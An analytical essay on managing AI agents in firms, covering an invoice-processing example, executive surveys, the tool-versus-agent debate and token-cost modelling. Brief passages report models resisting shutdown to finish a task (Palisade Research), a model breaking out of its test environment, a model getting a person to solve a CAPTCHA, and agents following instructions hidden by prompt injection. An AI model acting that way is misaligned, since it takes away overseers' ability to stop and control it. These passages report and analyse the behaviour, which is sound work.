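# AI agents that carry out whole tasks: whether they differ in kind from tools, and how firms manage and oversee them

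## The claim that agents need a new kind of management

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a stated goal by repeatedly choosing an action, taking it and observing the result. Most agents that businesses now use run on a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text from vast amounts of existing text. Firms use agents to process documents, answer customers' questions and write software. Agents appeal to firms because someone can hand over a task and get back a finished result without directing each step.

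Since 2025 a number of management researchers and consultants have argued that AI agents need a kind of management that firms do not yet have. They say agents fit neither the practices firms use for tools nor those they use for staff. Tools, in this sense, are devices or programs that a person operates and whose steps the user or designer has fixed. Firms buy them, write off their cost over some years and repair them when they break. Firms hire, train and supervise staff, and dismiss them if necessary. Whether they are right about agents depends partly on how agents work and partly on the evidence, which is more limited than their confidence suggests.

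### How an agent works

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for Australia's industry department, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe how an agent works in a three-step loop. The language model produces a plan for making progress on the task. Software around the model carries out an action, such as a database search, an email or a change to a record. The outcome goes back to the model as input, and the loop starts again. Reid and colleagues call the software that runs this loop the harness. A firm can also use the harness to set checkpoints, where certain actions wait for a person's approval. They warn that an agent "plans" only in the sense that it produces output we would associate with planning if a person had produced it.

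Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Work Agents*, a survey of the technical research, put more weight on what lies outside the agent. Someone has to set the task, its limits, the agent's permissions and the conditions under which the task counts as finished. The agent then acts in what they call a workspace, which consists of files, applications, records and messages that the agent changes and that other people may be changing at the same time. A person or a program then has to check the result against the request. The workspace probably matters most to a manager, because a wrong entry in the accounts stays there until somebody finds it, whereas a reader can ignore a wrong answer in a chat window.

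A chatbot that only answers questions returns text, and a person decides what to do with it. A scripted workflow acts on a firm's systems, but in an order its designer set in advance. It may use a language model at one point, say to read a scanned page, and still not be an agent, because the model does not determine what happens next. Reid and colleagues do not count a system as an agent unless it has the loop.

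Not everyone draws the line there. Xu and colleagues would count even a plain question-answering system as a minimal "work agent", provided that someone has delegated the answering and the answers get checked. Reid and colleagues point out that the loop is not new, since chess engines and self-driving cars have one too. They distinguish language-model agents by their generality. The choice of definition matters a good deal to anyone reading a survey in which thousands of executives say whether they "use agents", though not much to an engineer who knows which system is in use.

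### An invoice from receipt to payment

*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical mid-sized firm that sets up an agent in accounts payable, the office that checks and pays what the firm owes its suppliers. The firm names the agent Heath Ledger and gives it a job title, a job description and a monthly performance review. But the agent does ordinary office work that a clerk would typically have done by hand.

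| Step | Without the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The invoice arrives | A clerk opens it and types in the supplier, the amount and the due date | The agent extracts the same details |
| Matching | The clerk looks up the purchase order, the firm's record of what it agreed to buy, and compares the two | The agent makes the comparison and drafts a memo on any discrepancy, such as a wrong price or an odd quantity |
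| Missing papers | The clerk writes to whoever submitted the invoice and waits | The agent sends the request |
| Scheduling | The clerk adds the invoice to the next payment run | The agent does this itself in routine cases |
| Releasing the money | A manager approves the payment | A manager approves the payment |

In the last row, which is the same in both columns, a person must approve the action before it takes effect. Practitioners call this kind of arrangement a human in the loop. The rows above it show the agent's autonomy, the extent to which it acts without a person approving or directing its steps. The firm has delegated the work, meaning it has handed over both the task and some authority to decide how to do it.

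The manager's position has still changed. Previously, a clerk looked at every invoice before it reached the manager and could mention that something about a supplier seemed off. With the agent, the manager may be the first person to look at the invoice, and receives a summary, some links and a recommendation to approve, reject or hold it. The clerk, if the firm keeps one, handles the cases that the agent holds back.

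Suppose an invoice arrives without an order number. A clerk with a chatbot can paste in the text and get a draft email to the supplier, but must still send it and remember to follow up. A scripted workflow applies a rule its designer wrote for this case and puts the invoice in a queue for a person. An agent could search the supplier's open orders, find two that fit the amount, and write to the colleague who placed them to ask which is meant. Nobody wrote those steps in advance, and the agent could also make a mistake nobody planned for, such as picking the wrong order and carrying on.

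The case is invented, but *Genpact Study Finds the Real AI Challenge Begins After Deployment* (Mills, 2026) lists checking invoices against purchase orders among the jobs that agents already do inside large companies.

### The claim and the survey behind it

*The Emerging Agentic Enterprise* (Ransbotham, Kiron and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest statement of the claim that agents need a new kind of management. It is the ninth annual study of AI and business strategy by MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group (BCG). It draws on a spring 2025 survey of executives, with 2,102 analysed responses from more than 21 industries and 116 countries, and on interviews with 11 executives who lead AI work at large organisations. BCG sponsored the research, employs three of the five authors and sells advice on adopting AI, which is a reason to check the study's inferences more closely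 than its raw counts.

Their main finding is that 76% of respondents see agentic AI as more like a coworker than a tool. They also report that 35% of organisations had adopted it within two years and that another 44% planned to do so soon. They conclude from these figures and the interviews that agentic AI is unprecedented, "a tool that learns, a worker that is owned", and that managers must treat it as both a tool and a worker at once. They describe four tensions that result from this.

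The first concerns flexibility. Agents have some of the predictable scaling of tools and some of the adaptability of people. A firm that standardises a process enough for an agent to run it cheaply may lose the adaptability it wanted from the agent.

Agents have large initial costs and running costs that vary, and they can lose and gain value at the same time. This leaves a firm unsure when to buy them and how much to invest.

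The tension over control is the closest to the invoice case. A firm owns the agent as it owns equipment but has to supervise it as it would an employee, because its output can be unpredictable. Supervising every step would cancel out the savings from using the agent.

A firm can fit an agent into an existing process for a quick, modest gain, or it can rebuild the process around the agent and risk the technology advancing before the work is done.

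Ransbotham and colleagues are fairly careful to describe agents as both tools and coworkers. That qualification tends to get lost when the claim is repeated. MIT Sloan's *How to navigate the age of agentic AI*, a short summary for managers, advises managing agents more like human coworkers than like traditional tools. MIT Sloan's later *How organizations can capture value from digital colleagues* (2026) urges companies to begin managing AI as a "digital colleague".

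### What an opinion survey can show

A survey of this kind can show what the managers who answered it believed at the time. The 76% figure measures their attitudes rather than the systems themselves, but it is useful because a manager who regards a system as a coworker may well supervise it like one. The study did not compare firms that managed agents as staff with firms that managed them as software, and advising firms to take either approach would require that comparison.

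The question may also have raised the share who said colleague. According to iAfrica, 82% of African respondents said colleague and 18% said tool. These add up to 100%, so respondents probably had to pick one, with no option for those who thought an agent resembled neither.

Other answers in the same survey fit poorly with the headline finding. Only 14% of respondents agreed that AI systems now work independently of humans, and 10% that the systems have decision-making authority. Asked about AI's present role, 26% said that it acts as an assistant and no more than 13% that it acts as a colleague. These questions concerned AI in general rather than agents, which may explain part of the gap. The answers also date from spring 2025, and Reid and colleagues say that agents' abilities have risen rapidly since late 2024, so the 14% could well be higher today. Still, these answers seem unlikely to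 have come from people who were already working alongside autonomous colleagues.

Ransbotham and colleagues sometimes claim more than their data support. They write of an expected 250% growth in AI's decision-making authority, but that figure is the expected increase in the share of respondents who agree with a statement, from 10% now to 35% in three years, still a minority. They also report that 95% of respondents at the firms that have adopted AI most heavily say it has improved their job satisfaction, and suggest from this that firms do better by embracing the confusion between tool and worker than by resolving it. But people who are enthusiastic about AI are more likely to work at, or to have built, a firm that uses a lot of it, and that alone could explain the figure.

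Wiles and colleagues asked 1,261 managers in human resources and finance what their organisations did, rather than what agents resembled. Of these managers, 31% said their leadership presents AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their organisation lists AI agents on an organisational or workflow chart. Those shares are large for such a new practice, but well below three-quarters.

The 35% adoption figure also needs careful reading. BCG's press release on the study (2025) described these companies as "exploring" agentic AI, and BCG's *When AI Becomes a Colleague* (2025) says they are "starting to use" it. A firm with one pilot in one department could fit all of these descriptions.

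No 2026 edition of the survey seems to have appeared by early October 2026, and other surveys give widely different pictures of current use. In the Genpact survey that Mills describes, 79% of 2,005 executives reported agents in production, though Genpact is a business services firm that sells help with putting them there. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), the annual survey by the consultancy McKinsey, asked about scaling instead. It found that 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. The shares are lower within any single business function. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* gives the McKinsey figures as 12% for IT, the highest, and 3% for manufacturing. Deloitte's survey of 501 senior US business leaders,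 summarised in News Anyway's *Most Businesses Struggle with Agentic AI Adoption, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026), used a stricter measure and found that 15% had several agents working together at scale, while 43% were expanding their use and 42% were testing small numbers of agents.

These results are compatible if many firms have an agent running somewhere but few have handed over much of their work, which seems the most likely explanation. Many firms plan to go much further. Rzeczpospolita's *Nowe miejsca pracy w erze AI, ale niektórzy mogą stracić zatrudnienie* reports that a later BCG survey of 1,330 executives found that more than two-fifths of firms intend to give agents real autonomy by 2030, while about 5% have the means to do so safely.

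### Three premises to test

Without the comparison to coworkers, the argument for a new kind of management depends on three premises about the systems themselves, and evidence can support or weaken each one.

One premise is that the cost of an agent's work varies. Suppliers usually charge for a language model by the token, a unit of text, and each step the agent takes uses more tokens. If one invoice takes four steps and the next takes forty, they cost different amounts to process, even if both are for the same sum. A clerk's monthly salary does not vary in this way. *AI is changing enterprises, and already driving value* (Gibson, 2026) reports from BCG's later survey that seven in ten leaders now actively manage their token costs, so the variation is large enough for firms to notice. But firms manage varying electricity bills without a special theory, so variation alone does not show that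 agents need a new kind of management.

Agents' abilities also improve unevenly. Reid and colleagues describe agents as "jagged" compared with people, highly capable in some domains and much less so in others. A new version of the model might read smudged scans far better than the old one but be no better at handling a delivery that arrived in three parts. A manager who has watched a new clerk master difficult invoices can reasonably assume that the clerk can handle easy ones. That assumption may fail for an agent, and may need testing again each time the supplier changes the model.

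The third premise is that agents fail in unfamiliar ways. Reid and colleagues mention fabricated answers, losing track of a long task, sensitivity to small changes in the wording of an instruction, and misplaced confidence. A clerk who cannot find the delivery note will usually say so, but an agent might write a fluent memo confirming a delivery that never took place and recommend approval. Checks in accounts payable developed to catch mistyped amounts, duplicate bills and the occasional dishonest employee. A firm that delegates the work to an agent needs to know whether those checks would also catch such a memo before the manager releases the money.

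## Whether an agent differs from a tool in kind or in degree

Firms have long owned machines that cost varying amounts to run and sometimes fail in ways nobody expected. So all three premises could be true and an agent might still be a tool, only a more troublesome one. Whether it needs a new kind of management depends on whether firms can extend their existing practices to cover it.

If the difference is one of degree, firms can adapt their existing practices. A firm that checks one in fifty of an experienced clerk's invoices can check one in five of a new clerk's, and it could adjust its checks on an agent in a similar way. If the difference is one of kind, some practices will not apply at all, just as docking pay cannot apply to a spreadsheet. The answer may therefore vary from one practice to the next, which people who argue in general terms about "tools" and "coworkers" tend to overlook.

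Wladawsky-Berger (2026), who writes a blog on technology and leadership, describes the older view that tools automate tasks, people make decisions, and strategy determines how the two work together. An agent is hard to classify this way because it automates a task partly by making decisions.

### Five tests

A vague question becomes easier to handle if we ask about one property at a time. Five properties come up repeatedly when people compare agents with tools and staff:

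- who chooses the steps
- whether the system acts without someone operating it
- whether someone who has read its specification can predict what it will do
- whether anyone can sanction it, meaning impose a consequence that it has reason to avoid
- whether anyone owns it

A specification here is any written description of what the system or person should do, such as a formula, contract, job description or page of instructions.

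| | Who chooses the steps? | Does it act without an operator? | Can its specification predict its conduct? | Can anyone sanction it? | Does anyone own it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet | The user, by writing formulas | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Autopilot | The designer, while the pilot sets course and altitude | Yes, once a pilot engages it | Mostly, in conditions its designers foresaw | No | Yes |
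| Trading algorithm | The designer, or a model fitted to past data | Yes, faster than a person can follow | Its rules are predictable, their effects in a live market much less so | No | Yes |
| Invoice agent | The language model, within its permissions | Yes, up to the payment | Only in outline | No | Yes, though the firm often rents the model |
| Contractor | The contractor | Yes | Only in outline | Yes, by withholding payment or suing | No |
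| Employee | The employee, within a manager's instructions | Yes | Only in outline | Yes, up to dismissal | No |

Agents can act without an operator, but so can older automation. Autopilots have done it for decades, and a trading algorithm can place and cancel orders before anyone has read them. Like the other machines in the table, agents have owners and cannot be punished. A firm may rent the model behind its agent from a supplier, but firms also rent a lot of ordinary software.

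The choice of steps is a better way to distinguish an agent from a tool. A designer wrote down how an autopilot should respond when the aircraft drifts off course, but nobody wrote down how the invoice agent should deal with a missing order number. A chess engine also picks moves that nobody wrote down, but it lacks the generality that Reid and colleagues point to. The agent can choose any action its permissions allow, including sending messages to people who may act on them.

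Predictability covers two properties: whether a system gives the same output for the same input, and whether people can foresee what it will do in real use. A spreadsheet has the first property, while a language model may handle the same invoice differently each time. Plenty of older software does badly on the second. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives examples. Automated high-frequency trading is thought to have played a part in the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in US share prices. A hospital tool from the software company Epic, designed to warn physicians of sepsis, looked accurate in internal tests but then missed two-thirds of cases. Its developers had included among its inputs whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics for the condition. The tool only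 raised alerts, so even a system with no autonomy can fail badly in ways its owners didn't foresee.

The invoice agent's row resembles the contractor's in the first three columns and the spreadsheet's in the last two. No other row has that pattern. This mixture led Ransbotham and Kiron, two of the researchers behind the coworker survey, to call managing agents an unprecedented challenge. That seems too strong, since a guard dog also chooses its own steps, works unattended, sometimes surprises its owner, and cannot be held accountable for what it did. The combination is still new to most accounts departments.

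### The case for a difference in kind

Radar, the commentary site of the technology publisher O'Reilly, ran one of the more developed arguments for a difference in kind. The author discloses that their company, Redpanda, builds infrastructure for controlling agents, and says that the essay offers principles rather than products. But the author also argues that firms lack exactly this kind of infrastructure. The argument draws on experience and includes no measurements.

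The author names three differences between agents and people. First, agents are unpredictable in ways that firms are not equipped to handle. People also lie, cut corners and make mistakes, but societies have had centuries to develop contracts, laws and hiring practices in response. Second, questioning a clerk can expose an inconsistency, but an agent's invented statement often looks just like its accurate ones. Third, agents are open to prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in material the agent will read. The author compares this to a stranger slipping an employee a note telling them to ignore their orders and do something else, except that the agent follows the note.

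The author also describes agents as more capable than people, mostly meaning that they are fluent with software and very fast. Typing speed and the number of systems an employee knows limit the damage that one person can do. An agent that has misunderstood its task can act on that misunderstanding in every system it can reach before anyone notices.

The remaining difference is that agents are "directable to a fault". When an agent causes trouble, it has often carried out a bad plan faithfully rather than malfunctioned. Suppose a finance director tells the invoice agent to pay everything overdue by Friday. A clerk would probably ask whether that included the two invoices in dispute, while the agent might schedule them without asking.

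The author argues that agents combine the unpredictability of people with the reach of software, but lack people's judgment and software's consistency. People are unpredictable, but they are slow and object when an instruction looks wrong. Traditional software is fast and never objects, but it does the same thing each time. The author therefore concludes, as Ransbotham and colleagues do, that neither the rules for people nor those for software are enough.

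Not all of this supports a difference in kind. Speed and reach are old features of software, and a faulty payroll program can also underpay a thousand people overnight. The author allows that an agent will question a plan if someone explicitly tells it to, so its failure to push back is partly a fault in its instructions. The agent in the invoice example already holds odd invoices and recommends rejecting some. Querying an invoice is not the same as querying the finance director, but clerks do not always query the finance director either, and the essay gives no figures on how often people or agents object to a bad instruction.

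The point about sanctions is stronger. When something goes wrong, a manager can ask an employee what happened, and the author argues that the prospect of dismissal, a lawsuit or prosecution pushes people towards the truth as the stakes rise. An agent faces no such pressure and will give a confident, coherent account whatever the stakes. The firm therefore needs a complete record of the agent's inputs and outputs, stored where the agent cannot alter it.

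In a footnote the author suggests that this may be changing. Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, found that 8 of 13 leading models actively resisted being shut down when a shutdown would have kept them from finishing a task. On this view, firms might be able to use sanctions on a system that acts to preserve itself. That looks premature, since resisting a shutdown in a test is very different from working more carefully to avoid one, and it would be alarming for a firm to rely on a system's resistance to being shut down.

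The author is less committed to a difference in kind between agents and tools than the essay's best-known lines suggest. The author calls agents "a fundamentally new kind of coworker", but later writes that none of this is unprecedented, and that with the right infrastructure firms could manage agents the way they manage employees. Most of the proposed controls have familiar counterparts, such as identity badges, limited access and the rule that the same person may not both authorise and carry out a wire transfer. On balance, the essay reads more like a complaint that firms have not yet extended such controls to agents than an argument that they cannot.

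Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that advanced AI could cause human extinction, put more weight on how agents deal with obstacles. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point to a model from OpenAI that broke out of its test environment to repair a broken test, and another that thought of a way to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep programs out. If a screwdriver could devise and carry out a plan for leaving its toolbox, they write, it might be time to stop thinking of it as just a tool. These two episodes don't show how often such things happen in ordinary office work. But they do illustrate that when an agent is free to choose its own steps, whoever sets its limits has to think of ways around them that no designer wrote, which nobody has to do for a spreadsheet.

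### The case for a difference in degree

Autonomy comes in levels. Engineers grade driving automation from 0, where the driver does everything, to 5, where the car needs no driver. A firm could grade the automation of its invoice handling in much the same way.

At the lowest level, the system reads an invoice and shows the details to a clerk, who does the rest. One level up, it proposes a matching purchase order and waits for the clerk to accept it. The hypothetical firm is at the next level, where the agent does everything except release the money. The firm could also let the agent pay invoices under $500 while a person watches and can step in, which practitioners call a human on the loop. At the highest level, the agent would pay every invoice and an auditor would review a sample each quarter.

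The same model could be used in all five arrangements. Moving from one to the next mostly means changing some permissions and checkpoints in the harness, and it is hard to say which change turns a tool into another kind of thing. Gradual changes can still produce a difference in kind, as when warming water boils. Someone who believes in such a difference could point to the move from the second level to the third, where the model begins to decide what happens next. But the scale shows that "tool or agent" is a setting the firm chooses, and can change back, as much as a fact about what it has bought.

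Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case for continuity. They hold that AI is a tool that people can and should keep under control, and that doing so requires neither drastic policy nor technical breakthroughs. They compare it to electricity and the internet, which they consider "normal" technologies despite the great changes they brought. In their view, arguments about control focus too much on two extremes. At one, people leave safety decisions to the AI system and rely on its makers having trained it well. At the other, a person must approve every action, which removes much of the benefit of automation. That person ends up either approving actions without properly checking them or losing out to a competitor who checks less.

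They list many methods between the extremes, including many that engineers used long before language models existed. Auditors can examine a system before a firm starts using it and at intervals afterwards. Monitoring software can alert a person when the system behaves in ways the firm doesn't expect. Circuit breakers stop operations once some measure crosses a threshold, as trading curbs have done on stock exchanges since the Flash Crash. The security principle of least privilege gives each user or program only the access its task requires. In accounts payable, that might mean letting the agent read purchase orders but not change a supplier's bank details.

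They also expect a growing share of people's work to consist of controlling AI and specifying what it should do. They note that anyone who has outsourced a software project knows how much of the effort goes into saying unambiguously what is wanted. They call letting AI carry out larger tasks from end to end "an ever-present temptation", and they see a danger in it because people then see less of what is happening and control less of it. They think the danger will largely correct itself, since poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth using. That is plausible for supplier payments, where the firm loses its own money when the agent errs, but less so where somebody else bears the loss. Narayanan and Kapoor want regulation to make firms bear such losses.

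They describe the essay as stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition, and it has drawn much disagreement. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disputes six of its theses, including that controls are enough even if a system's aims are not what its makers intended. Whether controls are enough matters a great deal for systems much more capable than people and less for an agent that matches invoices, though that could change as firms use more capable models for the same job.

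The journalist Derek Thompson, writing in 2026, finds that the "normal technology" view fits much of the evidence so far. He cites average economic growth, low unemployment, and the AI researcher François Chollet's remark that AI cannot yet do any job from 2022 end to end. But these facts mostly concern how fast AI is changing the economy. An agent that could not do anyone's whole job can still finish a task without a person directing each step, and the manager who assigned the task still has to decide how to oversee the work.

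The remaining argument for continuity is that managers have always given work to people whose conduct they could not fully predict. SmartBrief's *The AI management advantage will decide the next productivity race* advises anyone delegating serious work to AI to state the objective, the audience, the constraints, examples of acceptable work, the failures to look for and the point at which the system should stop and ask. Most of these instructions would also be useful to a temporary clerk. According to the article, this structure looks a lot like "competent management", which would explain why experienced managers often adapt faster than people who are merely good with the technology.

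### Which practices carry over

In September 2025, MIT Sloan Management Review asked a panel of experts whether agents require new management approaches, and 69% agreed while 25% disagreed. Their answers don't show whether they think agents differ from tools in kind or in degree. Someone who regards agents as ordinary automation, only faster and less consistent, could still want new approaches. New trading curbs followed the Flash Crash, for example, although trading algorithms remained tools. Someone who thinks agents differ in kind might also expect audits and spending limits to control them well enough.

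It is more useful to ask which practices for managing workers would stop working with agents. Those that limit what a worker can do or check what the worker has done seem to carry over. Requiring a second signature works for an agent as it does for a clerk, and so does a spending limit, provided the payment system enforces it rather than leaving the agent to remember it.

Management practices that depend on the worker having something to lose do not work on AI agents. An employer cannot watch everything an employee does, which is an example of what economists call the principal–agent problem, where "agent" means anyone who acts on another's behalf. The employer therefore ties some of the employee's pay or prospects to results, so that self-interest reduces the need for supervision. A bonus for a year without duplicate payments may make a clerk more careful, but it has no effect on an AI agent.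 A firm can switch the agent off, but no one has shown that the prospect of being switched off makes it read invoices more closely. In this respect, AI agents differ in kind from staff but not from other machines.

Ransbotham and colleagues contend that traditional management frameworks will no longer work, but the practices firms use for tools hold up better than that, with one important gap. A firm that has tested a spreadsheet formula properly can stop testing it, whereas a good result from an agent is only evidence that the next one is likely to be good. Factories have long dealt with variable output by inspecting samples, so variability by itself is a difference of degree. But a factory inspector knows what to measure. When a system can choose steps that nobody listed, a firm cannot list everything it should inspect, and its old checks may cover the wrong things. That is probably the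 best candidate for a real difference in kind between agents and older automation, though it is much narrower than the breakdown Ransbotham and colleagues predict.

### Karnofsky, Branwen and the choice to build agents

If the level of autonomy is a setting, firms could leave it low. People worried about very powerful AI debated this option well before businesses had agents to manage. Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of such AI, for neglecting the difference between tools and agents.

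His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the user to decide whether to drive it. He described tools and agents as programs that both start by calculating which action would best achieve some measure, given the available data. A tool then summarises the calculation for a person, while an agent carries out the action. In almost all the software he knew of, programmers could separate these two steps, so they could build tools without building agents. He expected this to be far safer and still extraordinarily useful.

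Some people had told Karnofsky that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power ahead of their rivals. He replied that anyone so reckless would also ignore safety theory, so the remedy was security against such people. He also accepted that a tool might get more freedom over time, at least in gathering data, as people dropped steps of human review that had proved unnecessary. This is close to the graded autonomy described above and suggests that he never meant his line between tools and agents to stay fixed.

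In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the independent writer Gwern Branwen argued that economic pressure would turn tools into agents. He drew on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a human step takes up a fraction *p* of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the whole process at most 1/*p* times as fast. When a person accounts for half the delay in a trading decision, for example, better software can at most double the speed. Trading firms therefore remove people from the process. The risk is that people may not work out what is wrong in time, as happened at the trading firm Knight Capital, where losses mounted before anyone could intervene.

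Gwern also argued that agents would be better at thinking, not only at acting, because they can choose what to look at. For example, if the invoice agent can search the supplier's open orders, it will probably match invoices better than a system given only the invoice, even if it then only advises a clerk. He also thought the human check was less useful than it seemed. A summary may leave out the important drawback, and the more people trust a system, the less they check it. He accepted that regulation and fear of rare but very large losses might slow or stop the adoption of agents in some places.

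Karnofsky later gave the distinction less weight. In 2016 he published *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* and explained his reasons in a longer document for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He had not seen AI researchers use his argument. He had also learned more about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and thought it might make an effective agent much easier to build than an effective tool. He now saw a greater risk that the tool approach would prove infeasible, though he did not abandon it.

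In 2023 Ben West asked, in *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, whether anyone could yet judge the dispute. Business practice since then gives a partial answer, though both men in the dispute had in mind systems far more powerful than an invoice agent. Branwen seems to have been right that development would move toward agents. AI companies now build them, and Yudkowsky and Soares say, as he did, that this is because customers want them. Many firms also say they plan to give agents more autonomy.

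Karnofsky's separation of the two steps has held up better than his critics might have expected. The harness still keeps them apart, so a firm can put a person between them. The O'Reilly essay reports that most agent deployments that work in large firms rely heavily on human approval for safety, though it expresses doubt that this can continue as the number of agents grows.

The pressure to remove that person is also weaker in some kinds of work than in others. A trading firm loses money when its trades are delayed by milliseconds. But an accounts department may pay its suppliers once a week, on invoices that are not due for a month, so a manager can take an hour to approve a batch without delaying anything that matters. The incentive to drop that approval comes mostly from the cost of the manager's time, which the firm can weigh against the cost of a wrong payment.

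## What a delegated task costs

A manager who weighs the time spent on approvals against the risk of a wrong payment also needs to know what the agent's work costs. AI suppliers publish a price per token, but the number of tokens depends on what the agent does with each invoice, so the firm learns the total cost only when the agent stops.

### Why the bill for one task is open

At every step, the harness sends the model the record of the task so far, including the instructions, the documents the agent has opened and everything the model has written. The firm therefore pays for the model to process an invoice again at every step after the agent opens it.

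This makes long tasks disproportionately expensive. If the first call to the model contains B tokens and every step adds g more, the model reads KB + gK(K − 1)/2 tokens in total over K steps. With B at 5,000 and g at 1,000, the model reads 26,000 tokens over four steps and 980,000 over forty, almost 38 times as many for ten times the steps. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) derives a more general version of this rule and uses it to forecast how many tokens an agent will need.

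AI suppliers soften the effect through caching, which means charging less for text the model has recently processed. How much this helps depends on their prices. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, looked closely at Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that cached reading was the largest part of the bill because there was so much of it, even though output cost roughly 80 times as much per token. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, found a different split with Kimi K3, where output made up 2.7% of the tokens and 51.1% of the cost.

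Retrying also adds to the cost. In the more expensive runs that Bai and colleagues studied, agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files. Runs generally cost more on problems that every model failed than on problems that every model solved, probably because the models have no reliable way to recognise a hopeless task and stop. Some agents can also start other agents to handle parts of a task, and each of those has its own record to reread.

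### How much runs differ, and whether anyone can predict it

Bai and colleagues gave eight models four attempts at each of 500 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real faults in open-source software. On average, the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest, though in extreme cases some runs used 30 times as many tokens as others on the same problem. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next cheapest and then levelled off.

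Smékal tested only one model on five tasks, but repeated every setting fifteen times, for 2,700 runs in all. The typical spread in cost was a factor of 1.34, so if the usual run costs $2, about two-thirds of runs should fall between $1.50 and $2.70. Better instructions lowered the average cost without narrowing the spread. Cutting a full specification to a short description raised the average cost by 29.7%, and on one task by 115%.

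A manager's sense of how hard a task is does not reliably predict what it will cost to delegate. Experts estimated how long each SWE-bench problem would take a professional developer. In the data from Bai and colleagues, 6.7% of the problems rated at under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour.

The agents themselves do not predict their token use much better. Bai and colleagues asked each model to inspect the problem and estimate how many tokens it would use before starting. The correlation between estimated and actual use never exceeded 0.39, where 1 would be perfect, and every model tended to underestimate. For two models, producing the estimate cost more than twice as much as the task itself.

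A trial run predicts the cost of a new task better than data from other tasks does. When Smékal predicted the cost of a new task from the other four tasks, the median error was 161%. A single trial run costing 11 cents cut the error to 36%. A firm would still have had to budget 1.9 times the predicted amount to cover nine settings out of ten.

Forecasts also improve once the work is under way. Ouyang and colleagues compared their method with the best rival method across 96 combinations of task type, model and moment of prediction. Their method's error was on average 2.2% larger than the rival's before the start, but 27.8% smaller after the agent had completed some calls. For GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Verified, the average error fell from 144,000 tokens before the start to 80,000 during the run, partly because less of the run was left to predict.

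Most of this evidence concerns software, and other work may be easier to forecast. On a set of questions about long documents, the forecasts Ouyang and colleagues made before each task started were off by only 4.2% of average use. Processing a routine invoice, where the agent reads a few known documents, may well be closer to answering those questions than to fixing a software fault. A dispute is probably less predictable, but no published measurement of invoice agents seems to confirm this.

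An accounts department also rarely needs to know the cost of processing one invoice. A spread of 1.34 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 30%. If runs vary independently, the total for 1,000 similar invoices would vary by only about 1%, because expensive and cheap runs offset each other. Changes that affect every run do not cancel out, so a new model that reads twice as much before it answers would raise the whole month's bill.

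### The cost of an accepted result

Tokens are only part of what a firm pays for a finished invoice. Someone has to review the agent's work, some of it will need redoing, and some faults will get through. A simple formula puts these together:

- m is the model cost of one attempt
- r is the cost of reviewing one attempt
- s is the chance that the work is sound
- f is the chance that a reviewer passes faulty work
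- L is the loss from a fault that gets through

Assume that the reviewer always accepts sound work, and that the agent redoes rejected work from scratch, with the same chance of success each time. The reviewer then accepts an attempt with probability a = s + (1 − s)f. It takes 1/a attempts on average to get an acceptance, and each attempt costs m + r. Of the accepted results, a share (1 − s)f/a are faulty, and each of those costs L. The expected cost of an accepted result is therefore

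(m + r)/a + L(1 − s)f/a.

As an illustration, suppose that a disputed invoice has m = $2, r = $10, s = 0.8, f = 0.25 and L = $200. The reviewer then accepts 85% of attempts. Per accepted result, attempts and reviews cost $14.12, and faults that get through cost another $11.76.

| Case | Cost per accepted result |
|---|---|
| Starting case | $25.88 |
| Model cost doubles to $4 | $28.24 |
| The model is free | $23.53 |
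| Chance of sound work halves to 0.4 | $76.36 |
| Chance of sound work rises to 0.9 | $18.38 |
| Hurried review: r = $5, f = 0.5 | $30.00 |
| No review: r = 0, f = 1 | $42.00 |

Doubling the token bill adds $2.36 to the total cost, while halving the chance of sound work almost triples it. In this example the firm would gain more from slightly better work than from free tokens, though token costs attract attention because they are invoiced separately. The hurried review saves $5 per attempt, but the faulty work it lets through costs the firm more than that.

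These results depend on the inputs. If the agent's work were sound 98% of the time, skipping the review would cost $6.00 per invoice, compared with $13.20 for keeping it. Where one run uses hundreds of dollars' worth of tokens, m can easily exceed all the other costs.

The assumption most likely to fail is that each rerun has an independent chance of success. An agent that misread a contract term once may misread it every time. Suppose it always succeeds on 80% of disputes and always fails on the other 20%. Disputes in the first group cost $12 each. In the second group, the reruns end only when a reviewer passes a wrong answer, at an average cost of $248 per dispute. The overall average is $59.20, more than double the starting case, even though the agent is right just as often on its first attempt. A firm can avoid most of the extra cost by giving rejected work to a clerk after the first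 failure. Using a single value of s also ignores large differences between kinds of task. In addition, f will rise if reviewers have more work than they can check properly.

### Who pays when a run goes long

AI suppliers can charge by seat, by usage or by result. A seat is a fixed fee for each person who uses the system.

| Basis of charge | Who pays for unusually long runs? | Who pays for failed runs? |
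|---|---|---|
| Seat | The AI supplier, until it raises the fee or limits use | The AI supplier, within the same limits |
| Usage | The firm | The firm |
| Result | The AI supplier | The AI supplier, if the contract defines failure clearly |

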